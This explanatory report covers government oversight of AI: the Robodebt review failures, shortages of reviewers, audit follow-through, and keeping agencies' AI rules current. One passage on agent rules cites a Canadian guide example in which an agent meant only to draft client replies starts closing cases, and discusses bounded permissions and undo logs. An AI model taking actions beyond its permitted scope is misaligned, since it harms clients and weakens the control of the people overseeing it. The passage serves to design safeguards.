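In February the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice. The department sent the old and new advice in one document and said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that this was false, and that the department had held back the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that it was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined the conduct of six people and found that one senior Social Services official had intentionally misled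 the Ombudsman. It found that another official had misled colleagues in 2015, and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

In *Ombudsman Gives Evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman said that it had used its legal power to demand documents, including legal advice, and that the department had withheld some of them. Such a power is much less useful to a reviewer who doesn't know that a document exists.

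### What the Royal Commission concluded

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). By then the government had stopped relying on averages alone and had promised to return the money. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

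The commission also found that the Ombudsman's 2017 report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" by avoiding comment and lacking clarity, The Canberra Times reported. The commission considered the decision not to seek outside legal advice a failure to confront a fundamental issue.

The officials' deception explains only part of this failure, because the reviewers came close to the central fault and their own office kept it out of the report. Glenn told the commission that he had doubted the scheme's lawfulness despite the department's assurances, and that he should have referred the matter to a tribunal. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that his draft raised questions about legality but the final version left them out. Louise Macleod, a senior member of his staff, testified that her team had been worried about averaging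 but could not persuade him to include those concerns.

A follow-up review did not correct the omission. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. Five months later the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

The scheme also shows a risk of using contractors for reviews. In 2017 Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to help with the scheme's operational problems and write a report. The Royal Commission found that PwC had substantially completed the report, that the head of the department told PwC not to deliver it, and that the department paid the rest of the fee without ever receiving it. The anti-corruption commission later concluded that her conduct was not corrupt, but the department still had no report to act on. A contract for a review should therefore require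 the contractor to send the final report to the audit committee or the inspector general as well as to the managers who ordered it.

### Matching the reviewer to the system

The Ombudsman was independent of both departments, but his review depended heavily on what they told him. A reviewer at the benefits agency could avoid some of the same mistakes by asking early which law allows the agency to withhold a payment because of a score. If the agency has legal advice, the reviewer should also read the question the lawyers answered. If managers asked whether they could hold payments "in exceptional cases", the answer does not cover a tool that holds every payment above a score of 80.

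An agency can judge a reviewer's independence by asking who chooses the scope, who can delay or change the report, who decides the reviewer's next promotion or contract, and whether the reviewer can extract data directly. If the head of the fraud unit controls the first three, bringing in a reviewer from another team hardly helps. Reviewers also need a way to record disagreements with their own boss. The agency could require the final report to list any serious concern that the team raised and the lead reviewer rejected, with the reason.

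The sample schedule of 100 systems included 12 high-impact ones. An internal audit unit with time for three AI audits a year could audit each of these only once every four years, even if it audited no other AI. Reviewers from other teams would therefore have to do the six-monthly and yearly reviews, and internal audit could check the quality of those reviews. For the 60 internal tools, where a review takes a day, a trained colleague is enough.

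### When the reviewers leave

Staff shortages can also make reviews less independent. Between January and May 2025, the IRS unit for research and analytics lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about 10% of its total staff, according to GAO. Most had been directly involved in designing, developing or overseeing AI projects. The IRS later rehired some staff, but moved many of its AI specialists to other work because the unit was short of people elsewhere.

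The short-staffed governance team suspended quality reviews of the AI inventory in early 2025. The reviews had taken time because staff had to meet the owners of each use case to understand what it did. Without the reviews, the agency relied more on what the owners wrote about their own systems.

The IRS planned to use more AI but could not easily replace the people it lost. It was under an indefinite hiring freeze, and a government-wide rule allowed only one new hire for every four departures. Officials planned to train existing staff instead, which GAO expected to close some of the skill gaps but not all. The IRS could not say how large the gaps were because it had not identified which AI skills it needed. It agreed to identify them after GAO recommended it.

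The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by the same month. Even a full staff of ten could not have examined all of those in depth, and the department leaves most of the implementation to the armed services and defence agencies. Those bodies still need somewhere to take difficult questions, but the department's council for this purpose did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials at four of the department's components said that working together could have helped with problems they had during the gap, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

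GAO also asked ten Pentagon components about one AI use case each. In three cases, respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. The sample is too small to generalize to the whole department, and the answers don't show that the vacancies caused the uncertainty. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the division's staffing needs and define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets.

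Outside auditors need specialists too. GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes monitoring the government's use of AI and hiring AI experts (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). Agencies and their auditors may compete for the same people.

### Can AI tools make up for missing reviewers?

AI can save reviewers a lot of reading. The Veterans Affairs inspector general has used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations from its inspections of health facilities (Graham, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, 2026). Its national review of involuntary mental health holds, which also used the chatbot, found that 64% of facilities did not track the holds at all (Bureaucracy Times, *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets*, 2026).

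The same inspector general had examined this chatbot and one other when it criticised the department's lack of safeguards for clinical use. Inspectors face a similar risk to clinicians, because a summary that leaves out one nurse's complaint can look as complete as one that includes it. They should therefore check the material the chatbot left out as well as what it included.

Suppose auditors have 200 interview transcripts and ask a chatbot to find every mention of delayed medication. It selects 30, and the auditors read those and confirm 27. They then read a random 50 of the remaining 170 and find two mentions that the chatbot missed. That suggests it missed about seven (170 × 2/50 = 6.8), so it found roughly 27 out of 34, or 79%. Even if the auditors had found none in the 50, they could not have ruled out as many as eight missed mentions among the other 120 transcripts.

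Reading 80 transcripts instead of 200 would cut the work from 20 days to 8, assuming 45 minutes per transcript and a working day of seven and a half hours. If 79% is not good enough, the auditors can improve the instructions and test the chatbot again on a fresh sample, or read every transcript.

They also need to check every quotation and figure in the report against the original document, and keep their instructions to the chatbot and its answers in the audit file so that a colleague can retrace the work. Before uploading any interviews, they should find out where the supplier stores the text and who can read it, since some witnesses may have spoken in confidence about their managers.

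AI would help less with the problems that undermined the Robodebt review. A chatbot summarising the departments' letters would have repeated their false explanation unless it had other evidence to check it against. A good model with the text of the law might well have noticed that a yearly average is a poor substitute for fortnightly income, but Glenn's staff had already raised concerns about averaging. An agency short of reviewers can use AI to get through more evidence, but it still needs people who have the authority to demand missing documents and are willing to publish unwelcome findings.

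The auditors' own AI tools also need reviewing. GAO (2026) plans to revisit the strategy for its own use of AI at least once a year. An internal audit unit that uses a chatbot should list it in the agency's AI inventory, like any other use case, and have someone outside the unit review it.

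## Do reviews lead to repairs?

Reviews lead to some repairs, but many faults go unfixed for years. The best evidence comes from information security, where US law requires inspectors general to evaluate each agency's programme every year. AI reviews are too new to have a comparable record.

### From a finding to a repair

The auditors at the invented benefits agency found that honest claimants wait three months because the software stops payments before anyone looks at the claim. The agency could deal with the finding as follows:

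1. It names an owner. This should be one person with the authority to change the payment software. The head of the fraud unit can promise a repair but can't make one if the IT department controls the software.
2. It sets a deadline. Federal agencies have 30 days to repair critical security weaknesses. An AI fault may take longer, so the owner also agrees dates for the stages in between.
3. The owner looks for the cause. Perhaps the supplier delivered the software with automatic stops switched on, and nobody asked whether the agency wanted them. Hiring more investigators would then shorten the wait without removing its cause.
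4. The owner repairs the fault and its effects. A new setting helps future claimants, but the agency also has to find the people who are still waiting and pay them.
5. Someone else tests the repair on new claims.
6. The AI governance team searches for the same fault elsewhere. If the housing team bought a tool from the same supplier, its software may stop payments too.

Agencies are most tempted to skip the fresh test after a repair, because by then everyone believes the problem is solved. The IRS had been correcting mismatches between its lists of computer systems after an earlier audit. TIGTA's *The IRS's Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) credits the agency with progress, but the auditors also compared two of the lists themselves and found three cloud systems missing from the main one. Yearly audits make such checks routine. For example, GAO plans to follow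 up on the IRS's repairs to its financial controls in the next year's audit.

A "resolved" audit recommendation may not have been carried out yet. Federal auditors call a recommendation resolved when they and the agency agree on what to do, and closed when the work is finished. SBA OIG's *Report 26-10* (2026) made 17 new recommendations on security at the Small Business Administration, and states that managers "proposed corrective actions that resolved all recommendations". An agency that reports only its resolved findings to senior managers may not have repaired anything.

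### Suspending a system during the repair

US agencies must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, but many faults fall outside that rule, and the agency decides whether to keep using the tool while it fixes them. In the audit year, the fraud tool caught 252 frauds and stopped payments to 138 honest claimants. At that rate, if the tool stays on during a three-month repair, about 35 more honest people will temporarily lose their income. If the agency switches it off, it may miss about 63 frauds.

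The agency would do better to keep the scores and switch off the automatic payment stops. Investigators would still see the suspicious claims while claimants receive their money. Some of that money will go to fraudsters, and the agency may not recover all of it, but losing an overpayment does less harm than a claimant being evicted.

Full suspension makes sense if serious or hard-to-undo harm is ongoing and no partial measure would prevent it, or if the agency can't tell whom the fault affects. An AI tool that sometimes drops drug allergies from patient records meets both conditions. Before buying a system, the agency should decide how staff would do the work without it, because managers with no fallback will find reasons to keep a faulty tool running.

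Auditors shouldn't save an urgent finding for the final report. During the 2026 audit, the inspector general of the National Archives tested whether an intruder could break in and found security weaknesses. The office reported them separately in *Management Alert* (NARA OIG, 2026) so that managers would act at once.

### The case that audit becomes a ritual

The best-known sceptic is Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditing had spread through British public life faster than evidence that it worked. Auditors can rarely examine all the work an organisation does, so they examine its systems for controlling the work. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, producing the documents auditors want. Sometimes a separate office does this with little effect on anyone else, and sometimes the paperwork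 harms the work itself. The audit then reassures people whether or not the service has improved, and if a scandal follows, the usual response is more auditing.

This could happen at the benefits agency. Auditors complain that investigators paste the same sentence into every file, so the agency changes the form to require at least 50 words. Investigators then write 12 longer paragraphs and paste those instead. The next year, auditors find varied, detailed reasons and close the finding, but claimants wait as long as before and investigators have less time to read the files.

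If Power is right, repeated audits should produce better paperwork and satisfied auditors without much improvement in what the paperwork describes.

### The record of yearly security evaluations

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2014 requires a yearly independent evaluation of every agency's security programme. Inspectors general rate each programme on a five-level scale. At level 2 an agency has written policies, at level 3 it carries them out consistently, and at level 4 it also measures whether they work. A programme at level 4 normally counts as effective.

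The scale was a response to box-ticking. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, describes earlier evaluations as largely yes/no questions, such as whether an agency had given its staff security training. An agency could answer yes even if its staff had learned nothing from it.

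Large agencies have done poorly on the new scale. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), inspectors general rated only eight of 23 large civilian agencies effective in fiscal year 2022. The number was seven in 2020 and five in 2021, and it never exceeded eight from 2017 to 2022. GAO also listed each agency's ratings in five areas of security for 2021 and 2022. Of those 115 ratings, 81 stayed the same, 23 rose and 11 fell. Seven agencies had no change in any of the five areas.

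Later results for individual agencies vary:

- The IRS was "not effective" in both 2025 and 2026, and fell short in the same three of six areas each time. In 2026, six of seven sampled systems had critical weaknesses that the agency had not repaired within 30 days, as Bracken (2026), in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*, reports.
- The Department of Health and Human Services failed again in 2024, with findings similar to the previous year's, according to Fox, in *OIG again deems HHS' infosec program ineffective*.
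- The Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas in 2025. FedScoop quotes its inspector general's finding that the agency had defined policies but not consistently carried them out. It got worse in three areas, and 13 recommendations from four earlier evaluations were still open.
- The Environmental Protection Agency improved. In 2021 and 2022 it was at level 3 in all five areas, but EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) puts it at level 4 overall for 2025.

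The IRS figure for 2026 looks alarming beside the previous year's, when TIGTA reported that the agency had repaired 97% of critical weaknesses within 30 days. But one figure counts weaknesses and the other counts systems. Suppose each system has 60 critical weaknesses a year and the IRS repairs 97% of them on time. The chance that a system has no late repairs is

0.97^60 ≈ 0.16

so about six systems in seven would have at least one. The two results could therefore describe the same performance. Managers need both figures, since an intruder may need only one open weakness.

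Agencies overall have also improved more than the headline ratings suggest. Across more than 80 agencies of all sizes, CIGIE found that the share rated effective stayed at about 60% from 2020 to 2023. But from 2021 to 2023, average ratings rose on 18 of the 20 measures that inspectors check every year. An agency that moves from level 2 to level 3 has started to do what its policies describe, but it usually still isn't rated effective, so its progress doesn't raise that share.

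Some of the changes reflect how inspectors measured. In 2022 they assessed 20 measures, down from 57 the year before, and results improved at large agencies but got worse at small ones. Inspectors also have discretion over the final verdict. In 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency passed with level 3 in every area, while the departments of Justice and Labor failed with two areas at level 4 and three at level 3.

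### Does the record support Power?

In GAO's survey, 12 of 24 agency technology offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general thought that the security metrics did not always accurately show whether a programme was effective. Officials also described audits of large agencies in which inspectors asked the same divisions for the same documents every year.

The General Services Administration, which provides buildings and purchasing services to other agencies, prepares for audits by using checklists, rating itself in each area and giving its inspector general the supporting documents. Its leaders aim for a level 5 rating. Officials told GAO that this work had improved security, and it may well have, because the checklists cover recurring findings. But an agency that cared only about its rating would do much the same, so the preparation alone doesn't show that security improved.

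The record fits less well with Power's claim that audits give comfort. Inspectors general told most large agencies year after year that their security was inadequate. They could do so partly because they tested systems as well as reading policies. Often their warnings were accurate but did not lead to full repairs, a problem that needs a different remedy from false comfort.

Other repairs went beyond paperwork. Over two years, the IRS bought a tool for assessing its suppliers' security risks, completed 47 assessments by February 2024 and later added quality checks. As the work progressed, TIGTA raised the agency's rating for managing these risks in two steps, from level 2 to level 4. Power might reply that assessments are also paperwork, and the rating does not show whether any supplier became safer.

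The evidence shows that repeating a review is not enough to make agencies fix the problems it finds. It does not prove that yearly reviews cause improvement. Every agency has them, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison, and attackers' methods also change.

### Why faults stay open

Inspectors general most often cite weak accountability among managers as a factor in ineffective security. In GAO's survey, 21 of 24 did so, although only seven called it significant. Nineteen named a lack of resources, and 12 named unclear responsibilities. Giving each repair a named owner and a deadline helps with accountability and unclear responsibilities, but agencies still need money for repairs such as new software.

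An IRS plan from October 2019 to repair weaknesses in how users prove their identity was still open in 2025. The IRS also had 72 systems without current plans to encrypt stored data. In June 2025 it told TIGTA that it had cancelled the encryption programme because of changing priorities. An agency may have good reasons not to repair a fault, but a senior official should then accept the risk in writing and set a date to review it. Otherwise a decision not to repair a fault looks the same in the records as a delay.

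The yearly evaluation of the IRS doesn't include recommendations. TIGTA makes those in separate audits, so the evaluation can show that the agency is still at level 2 without assigning anyone to fix the problem.

At Veterans Affairs, by contrast, auditors do recommend fixes each year, but most are repeated from earlier audits. Only two of the 19 recommendations for fiscal year 2025 were new, according to ExecutiveGov. The auditors closed six earlier ones after finding the problems solved. If all six closed during that audit, the department began with 23 open recommendations and completed about a quarter of them. If it completed the same share of the remaining ones each year, it would take more than two years to complete half of the original 23.

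Veterans Affairs rejected the recommendations. MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* reports that the department argued the audit did not fully reflect the current state of its security. The department may be right, because the report came out in late July 2026, almost ten months after the fiscal year ended. The auditors could settle this by retesting the disputed items, and they plan to check the unresolved recommendations in the 2026 audit.

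### GAO's recommendations on AI

It is too early to calculate a completion rate for GAO's AI recommendations from spring 2026. Four come from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), which examined 13 AI purchases at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. All four agencies agreed with the recommendations. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed what the agency did, so some agencies may have finished work that the public list doesn't yet show.

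Older recommendations give some idea of how long repairs may take. OMB, which sets the rules for these reviews, has been slow to fix faults that auditors found in them. In January 2024 GAO made two recommendations to OMB for improving the FISMA measures, for example by linking them to performance goals and to the causes of weak security. A year later OMB said it was acting on them but gave no details, and both were still open in February 2025. OMB had also rejected a March 2022 recommendation for a more precise overall rating.

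The April 2026 report also found that the four agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. OMB wants agencies to share such knowledge through an online collection that the General Services Administration built, but that agency had no policy of collecting its own lessons either.

When agencies don't share what they learn, it is harder to search for the same fault elsewhere. Suppose one department discovers that its contract doesn't let auditors test a supplier's model, and negotiates a clause that does. Another department buying from the same supplier next month could copy the clause if it knew about it. GAO mentions contract terms on data rights and testing among the practices that agencies are missing the chance to share. A short entry after each purchase, with the problem and the wording that solved it, would probably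 be more useful than a long report that buyers have no time to read.

### Measuring whether reviews work

An agency can count reviews and closed findings easily, but both numbers can rise without any benefit to the public. Four other measures are more informative:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | Share of findings that the agency repaired and retested within a set time, including findings still open | Managers may close the easy part and record the rest as a new finding |
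| Repeat findings | Share of this year's findings that an earlier review had already reported | The share falls if reviewers stop checking old faults |
| Failures that reviews found first | Share of all serious known failures that a review found before a complaint, a journalist or an outside auditor did | It leaves out failures that nobody found, and rises if complaining becomes harder |
| Effect on the public | The harm itself, such as the number of days honest claimants wait | It may change for other reasons, such as a fall in claims |

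Average repair time can make an agency look faster than it is if it counts only completed repairs. Suppose reviewers report ten faults in January. The agency repairs six in an average of 40 days, and the other four are still open a year later. The 40-day average leaves out those four, just as it would have left out the IRS repair plan from 2019. It is more honest to report that the agency repaired 60% of the faults within a year, and to list how long each of the others has been open.

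Averages can also hide slow agencies. GAO reported that large civilian agencies took a mean of 20 days to resolve a security incident in 2022, but two of them took 131 and 168 days. If the mean weights all 23 agencies equally, the other 21 averaged less than eight days.

At Veterans Affairs, 17 of the 19 recommendations (89%) were repeats. At the Small Business Administration, 13 of 30 open recommendations (43%) were old. The Small Business Administration's total included 17 new problems, so its lower share doesn't mean that it was doing better. A high share of repeats suggests that an agency has trouble finishing repairs. Many new findings suggest that new faults are appearing or that auditors are looking harder.

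To measure how often reviews find failures first, the agency needs a single list of all serious failures, no matter who found them. Suppose 20 came to light last year. Reviews found eight, claimants' complaints revealed nine, and the inspector general found three, so reviews were first in 40% of cases. A rise to 60% the next year would be encouraging, but with only 20 failures a year, it could easily be chance. The agency should combine several years of results before drawing a conclusion. Meanwhile, it should read the 12 failures that last year's reviews missed to see which check would have caught each one.

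## How does an agency keep its own AI rules up to date?

An agency can revise its AI rules in full about every two years and fix urgent gaps in between, guided by a running list of cases the rules failed to cover. Every check described so far depends on the rules. A tool they leave out gets no inventory entry, rating or review, even when everyone has followed the rules.

### How new instructions change the count

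The US inventory instructions for 2024 and 2025 use the same legal definition of AI, from a 2019 defence law, but differ on what agencies must list. According to GAO, a change in 2024 meant that agencies no longer had to list every regression model. This could shrink an agency's list even if its use of AI stayed the same.

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) was also unclear on this point. It stated that no system is too simple to count as AI, so one agency could have kept its simple models on the list while another removed them, both in good faith.

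OMB changed more the following year:

| Subject | 2024 instructions | 2025 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Retired systems | Stay on the list, marked as no longer in use | Appear as retired in one inventory, after which agencies may drop them |
| Research | Excluded, unless it influences decisions about people or will move into operations | Also included if it aims to develop a particular application for the agency |
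| Common office uses | One entry for each use case | Agencies may report 20 kinds collectively |
| Action without a human | Agencies say whether a rights- or safety-impacting system can take significant action without direct human involvement | No such question |

Totals from different years are therefore hard to compare. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies for 2025 and about 2,133 from 41 agencies for 2024, a rise of 69%. Without NASA, which began listing its research projects, the rise is 51%. The article also describes the total as more than doubling, which is true only against the first 2024 count of 1,700 reported by FedScoop.

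### Keeping a comparable series

When the instructions change, an agency can count its systems under both the old and the new rule for one year. Suppose it has these systems:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression models | 30 | 35 |
| All other AI | 70 | 90 |
| Total under the 2023 rule | 100 | 125 |
| Total under a rule that omits simple regression | 70 | 90 |

The agency's use of AI grew by at least a quarter if either rule is applied to both years. But the figures it publishes, 100 for 2023 and 90 for 2024, show a 10% fall because each year was counted under a different rule.

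Staff can do this only if the inventory records what kind of model each system uses. Entries should hold plain facts, such as the type of model, the start and end dates, and what the system can do without approval, so that staff can apply later definitions to earlier years. The agency should also keep retired systems in its internal list after OMB allows it to drop them, because if a supplier admits to a fault in an old model, the agency will need to know who used it.

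Agencies also need to take care when reporting categories change. In June 2025 the IRS was still sorting its AI into five stages of development, while OMB's new form had four. A system in the old "implementation and assessment" stage could be a pilot or still awaiting deployment, so someone has to check each entry rather than convert them all automatically.

### Three IRS policies in 21 months

The IRS issued its first interim AI policy in May 2024, after an October 2023 executive order and OMB memo M-24-10 directed agencies to set up AI rules. Under the policy, the AI Assurance Team reviewed use cases centrally, and a board then reviewed those the team considered high-risk.

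In January 2025 the new administration rescinded the order and told OMB to revise its guidance. The IRS replaced its policy on 11 March and suspended both layers of review. OMB did not rescind M-24-10 until 3 April, so the IRS went without its central reviews for 23 days while the old government-wide requirements were still formally in force.

The third version, dated 10 February 2026, incorporated M-25-21 and the Treasury's compliance plan of December 2025. It restored central review for high-impact AI, but only 52 days before OMB's deadline for putting the safeguards in place.

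This version also closed most of the gap that had kept contracted and law enforcement tools out of the inventory. The IRS manual now explicitly covers commercial products, AI embedded in other software, AI that third parties develop for the agency, and free online services that staff use for work. A unit with AI too sensitive for the main inventory must keep its own database, tell the AI governance office how many use cases the database holds and who maintains it, and make it available for oversight on request. The office can then tell when a unit has reported nothing, without seeing the details of an investigation.

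Part of the gap could reopen because the inventory excludes AI that a contractor uses "incidentally", meaning by its own choice and not because the IRS requires it. Many contracts specify only a result, so a contractor could argue that any AI it uses to get there is its own choice. The IRS is adding the AI that ID.me uses to verify identities, but another unit could read this exception differently. The IRS could prevent this by requiring an entry whenever a contractor's AI affects a decision about a taxpayer, even if the contractor chose to use it.

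GAO's draft report was with the IRS for comment when the new policy came out. The policy dealt with part of one recommendation, so GAO narrowed that recommendation to the agency's internal communications.

### Scheduled revision in Canada, Australia and the United States

Canada first tried to review its rules on automated decisions every six months. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) called for these reviews from April 2019. By April 2022, six reviews should have taken place, but the secretariat was only starting consultations on the third.

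Three of the secretariat's staff, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, explained why the schedule failed in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They reported that the amendments from the first review had taken more than 18 months to finalise, so a new review fell due long before the last one had produced any change. The team was nearly always in "review mode", which left less time to help departments apply the rules. Departments had also published only five impact assessments, too few to provide much evidence of what needed changing.

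The team that argued for a lighter review schedule also did the reviews, so it had an interest in the change. But the amendment dates support its argument. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025, so the text changed about every two years whatever the official review interval. The 2023 version adopted a two-year interval and let the government's Chief Information Officer call for extra reviews. At the same pace, the next amendments would come in mid-2027.

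Despite frequent reviews, the directive still had its largest gap, which was that it covered services to the public but not decisions about the government's own employees. Media reports then revealed that departments were using automated tools in hiring. Bitar and colleagues also found that the word "recommend" confused departments. The secretariat meant to include tools that only extracted text from an application, but such tools didn't seem to recommend anything. The 2023 version covers any system used to make a decision "or a related assessment about a client".

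Australia has no fixed interval for updating its policy on government use of AI. The first version took effect in September 2024 and the second in December 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The second version added accountability for each use case and actions that depend on its risk. APS Academy, the public service's training body, still listed that version when it last updated its summary in July 2026. Agencies must report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, which writes the policy. These reports are useful for revising it because they show the agency where the risks are.

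In the United States, OMB requires each agency to publish a compliance plan within 180 days of its memorandum M-25-21 or any update to it, and then every two years until 2036. The first plans were due on 30 September 2025, although the Treasury's came in December, and the next are due in 2027. Each plan must cover changes to the agency's internal AI guidelines, so its deadline is a natural time to revise them. But the plan only has to show how the agency will comply with the memorandum, so an agency could publish every plan on time without checking whether its rules suit the AI its staff now use.

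### Do the rules fit AI agents and new office software?

AI agents test whether rules written for chatbots still work, because an agent can act as well as produce text. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of a meeting:

1. The software suggests times, and a person sends the invitations.
2. The software proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval.
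3. The software books the meeting on a general instruction and notifies the user.
4. The software watches for changes in people's availability and proposes or makes new arrangements within set limits.

OMB's list of common uses has one line for scheduling internal meetings with AI, so an agency could report all four levels the same way. This matters little for meetings, but the list also has one line for writing first drafts, and an agent that drafts letters may later gain the ability to send them. OMB dropped its question about action without human involvement just as the answer was becoming more useful. An agency can put the question back in its own inventory for every system, not only high-impact ones.

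The IRS manual's AI rules cover agents, but some fit them poorly. The legal definition of AI includes "an intelligent software agent", so the inventory rules apply. But the manual defines generative AI by the content it produces, and forbids staff to use that content in government business without direct human review. A claims officer can review a draft letter before sending it, but if an agent updates 400 claim files overnight, the officer sees the changes only after they have taken effect.

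The Canadian guide adds two principles for such cases. "Bounded autonomy" means an agent has narrow, explicit permissions, ideally only to read and draft. "Recoverability" means staff can stop the agent and undo what it did, using a log that it cannot alter. In one of the guide's examples, an agent meant only to draft replies to clients starts closing their cases, because the ticketing software treats certain replies as final. An automatic pause and a tested way to reopen cases limit the harm.

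The guide also advises departments to reassess an agent when its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, and to pause it when its owner leaves unless someone else takes over. An agency could add both kinds of event to its triggers. The IRS's examples of changes that require new records include retraining and new data, but not changes to permissions.

New features in office software can go unnoticed in a similar way. The IRS lets teams report a commercial AI product collectively if its use is on OMB's list, it is not high-impact and nobody has customised it substantially. A writing assistant meets these conditions, and may still meet them if the supplier later lets it send letters by itself, because the new function is part of the standard product. An agency could catch this by excluding from collective reporting any tool that can change records or send anything outside the agency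 without a person's approval.

### How often should the rules change?

When an agency revises its rules, staff need time to adapt to them as well as to write them. If a new policy required two hours of training for each of 500 staff and six hours of work on each of 100 inventory entries, adapting to it would take 1,600 hours, or about 213 working days. The earlier sample schedule has 570 days of reviewing, so an agency that rewrote its rules every year would spend more than a third as much time adapting to them as reviewing its AI.

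Older systems also need time to adapt. After the 2023 amendments, Canada gave existing systems a year to meet the new requirements. If the rules changed every year, those systems would always be in transition, and nobody could tell whether a rule worked before the next one replaced it. The IRS had this second problem when it suspended its central reviews after less than ten months.

But a rule whose text stays fixed can leave people unprotected for years, as happened to Canadian public servants. An expiry date forces officials to decide whether to keep a rule. OMB's December 2025 memorandum on language models, for example, lapses after two years unless OMB's director extends it. However, agencies had to change their purchasing policies by March 2026 for a rule that may disappear in December 2027, and some may prefer to wait for it to expire.

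Guidance on applying an existing rule is quicker. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how existing law on government records applies to AI inputs, outputs and audit trails. Such guidance can also leave reviewers with fewer records to examine. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. If staff interpret that phrase broadly, a reviewer may later find no record of how a chatbot contributed to a decision.

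A sensible compromise is to keep the main duties stable for two years and put examples, forms and lists of presumed high-impact uses in an annex that the agency can update at any time. Most of these updates would affect only a few systems.

### Feeding findings and incidents into the next revision

The IRS manual tells its AI team to watch for new federal guidance and update the policy as needed. An agency should also learn from its own failures, which it could do as follows:

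1. The AI governance team logs every audit finding, incident, upheld complaint and staff question about whether a rule applies. For each, it notes whether someone broke a clear rule, misunderstood an unclear one, followed one that did not work, or had no rule to follow.
2. Each quarter, the team looks for gaps that could harm people soon and issues a temporary instruction for each, with an expiry date no later than the next full revision.
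3. Before staff get a new kind of tool, someone takes it through the existing rules on paper. Would it enter the inventory? Which rating would it get? Who would notice if it gained new permissions?
4. Every two years, the team drafts a full revision and tests it on 20 real cases, including past failures. Two people from different units classify each case separately. If they disagree on six, the wording needs more work.
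5. The agency publishes a short list of the changes, the systems they affect and the deadlines, and counts its inventory under both versions.
6. Six months later, an internal auditor asks a sample of the people affected what the new rule requires of them.

The log should also prevent unnecessary rule changes. IRS staff left out the expected benefits of their use cases even though the instructions were clear, so a form that rejects blank fields would have helped more than a new rule. But at the invented benefits agency, investigators who paste in the same reason every time are following the rule, so the rule needs to change.
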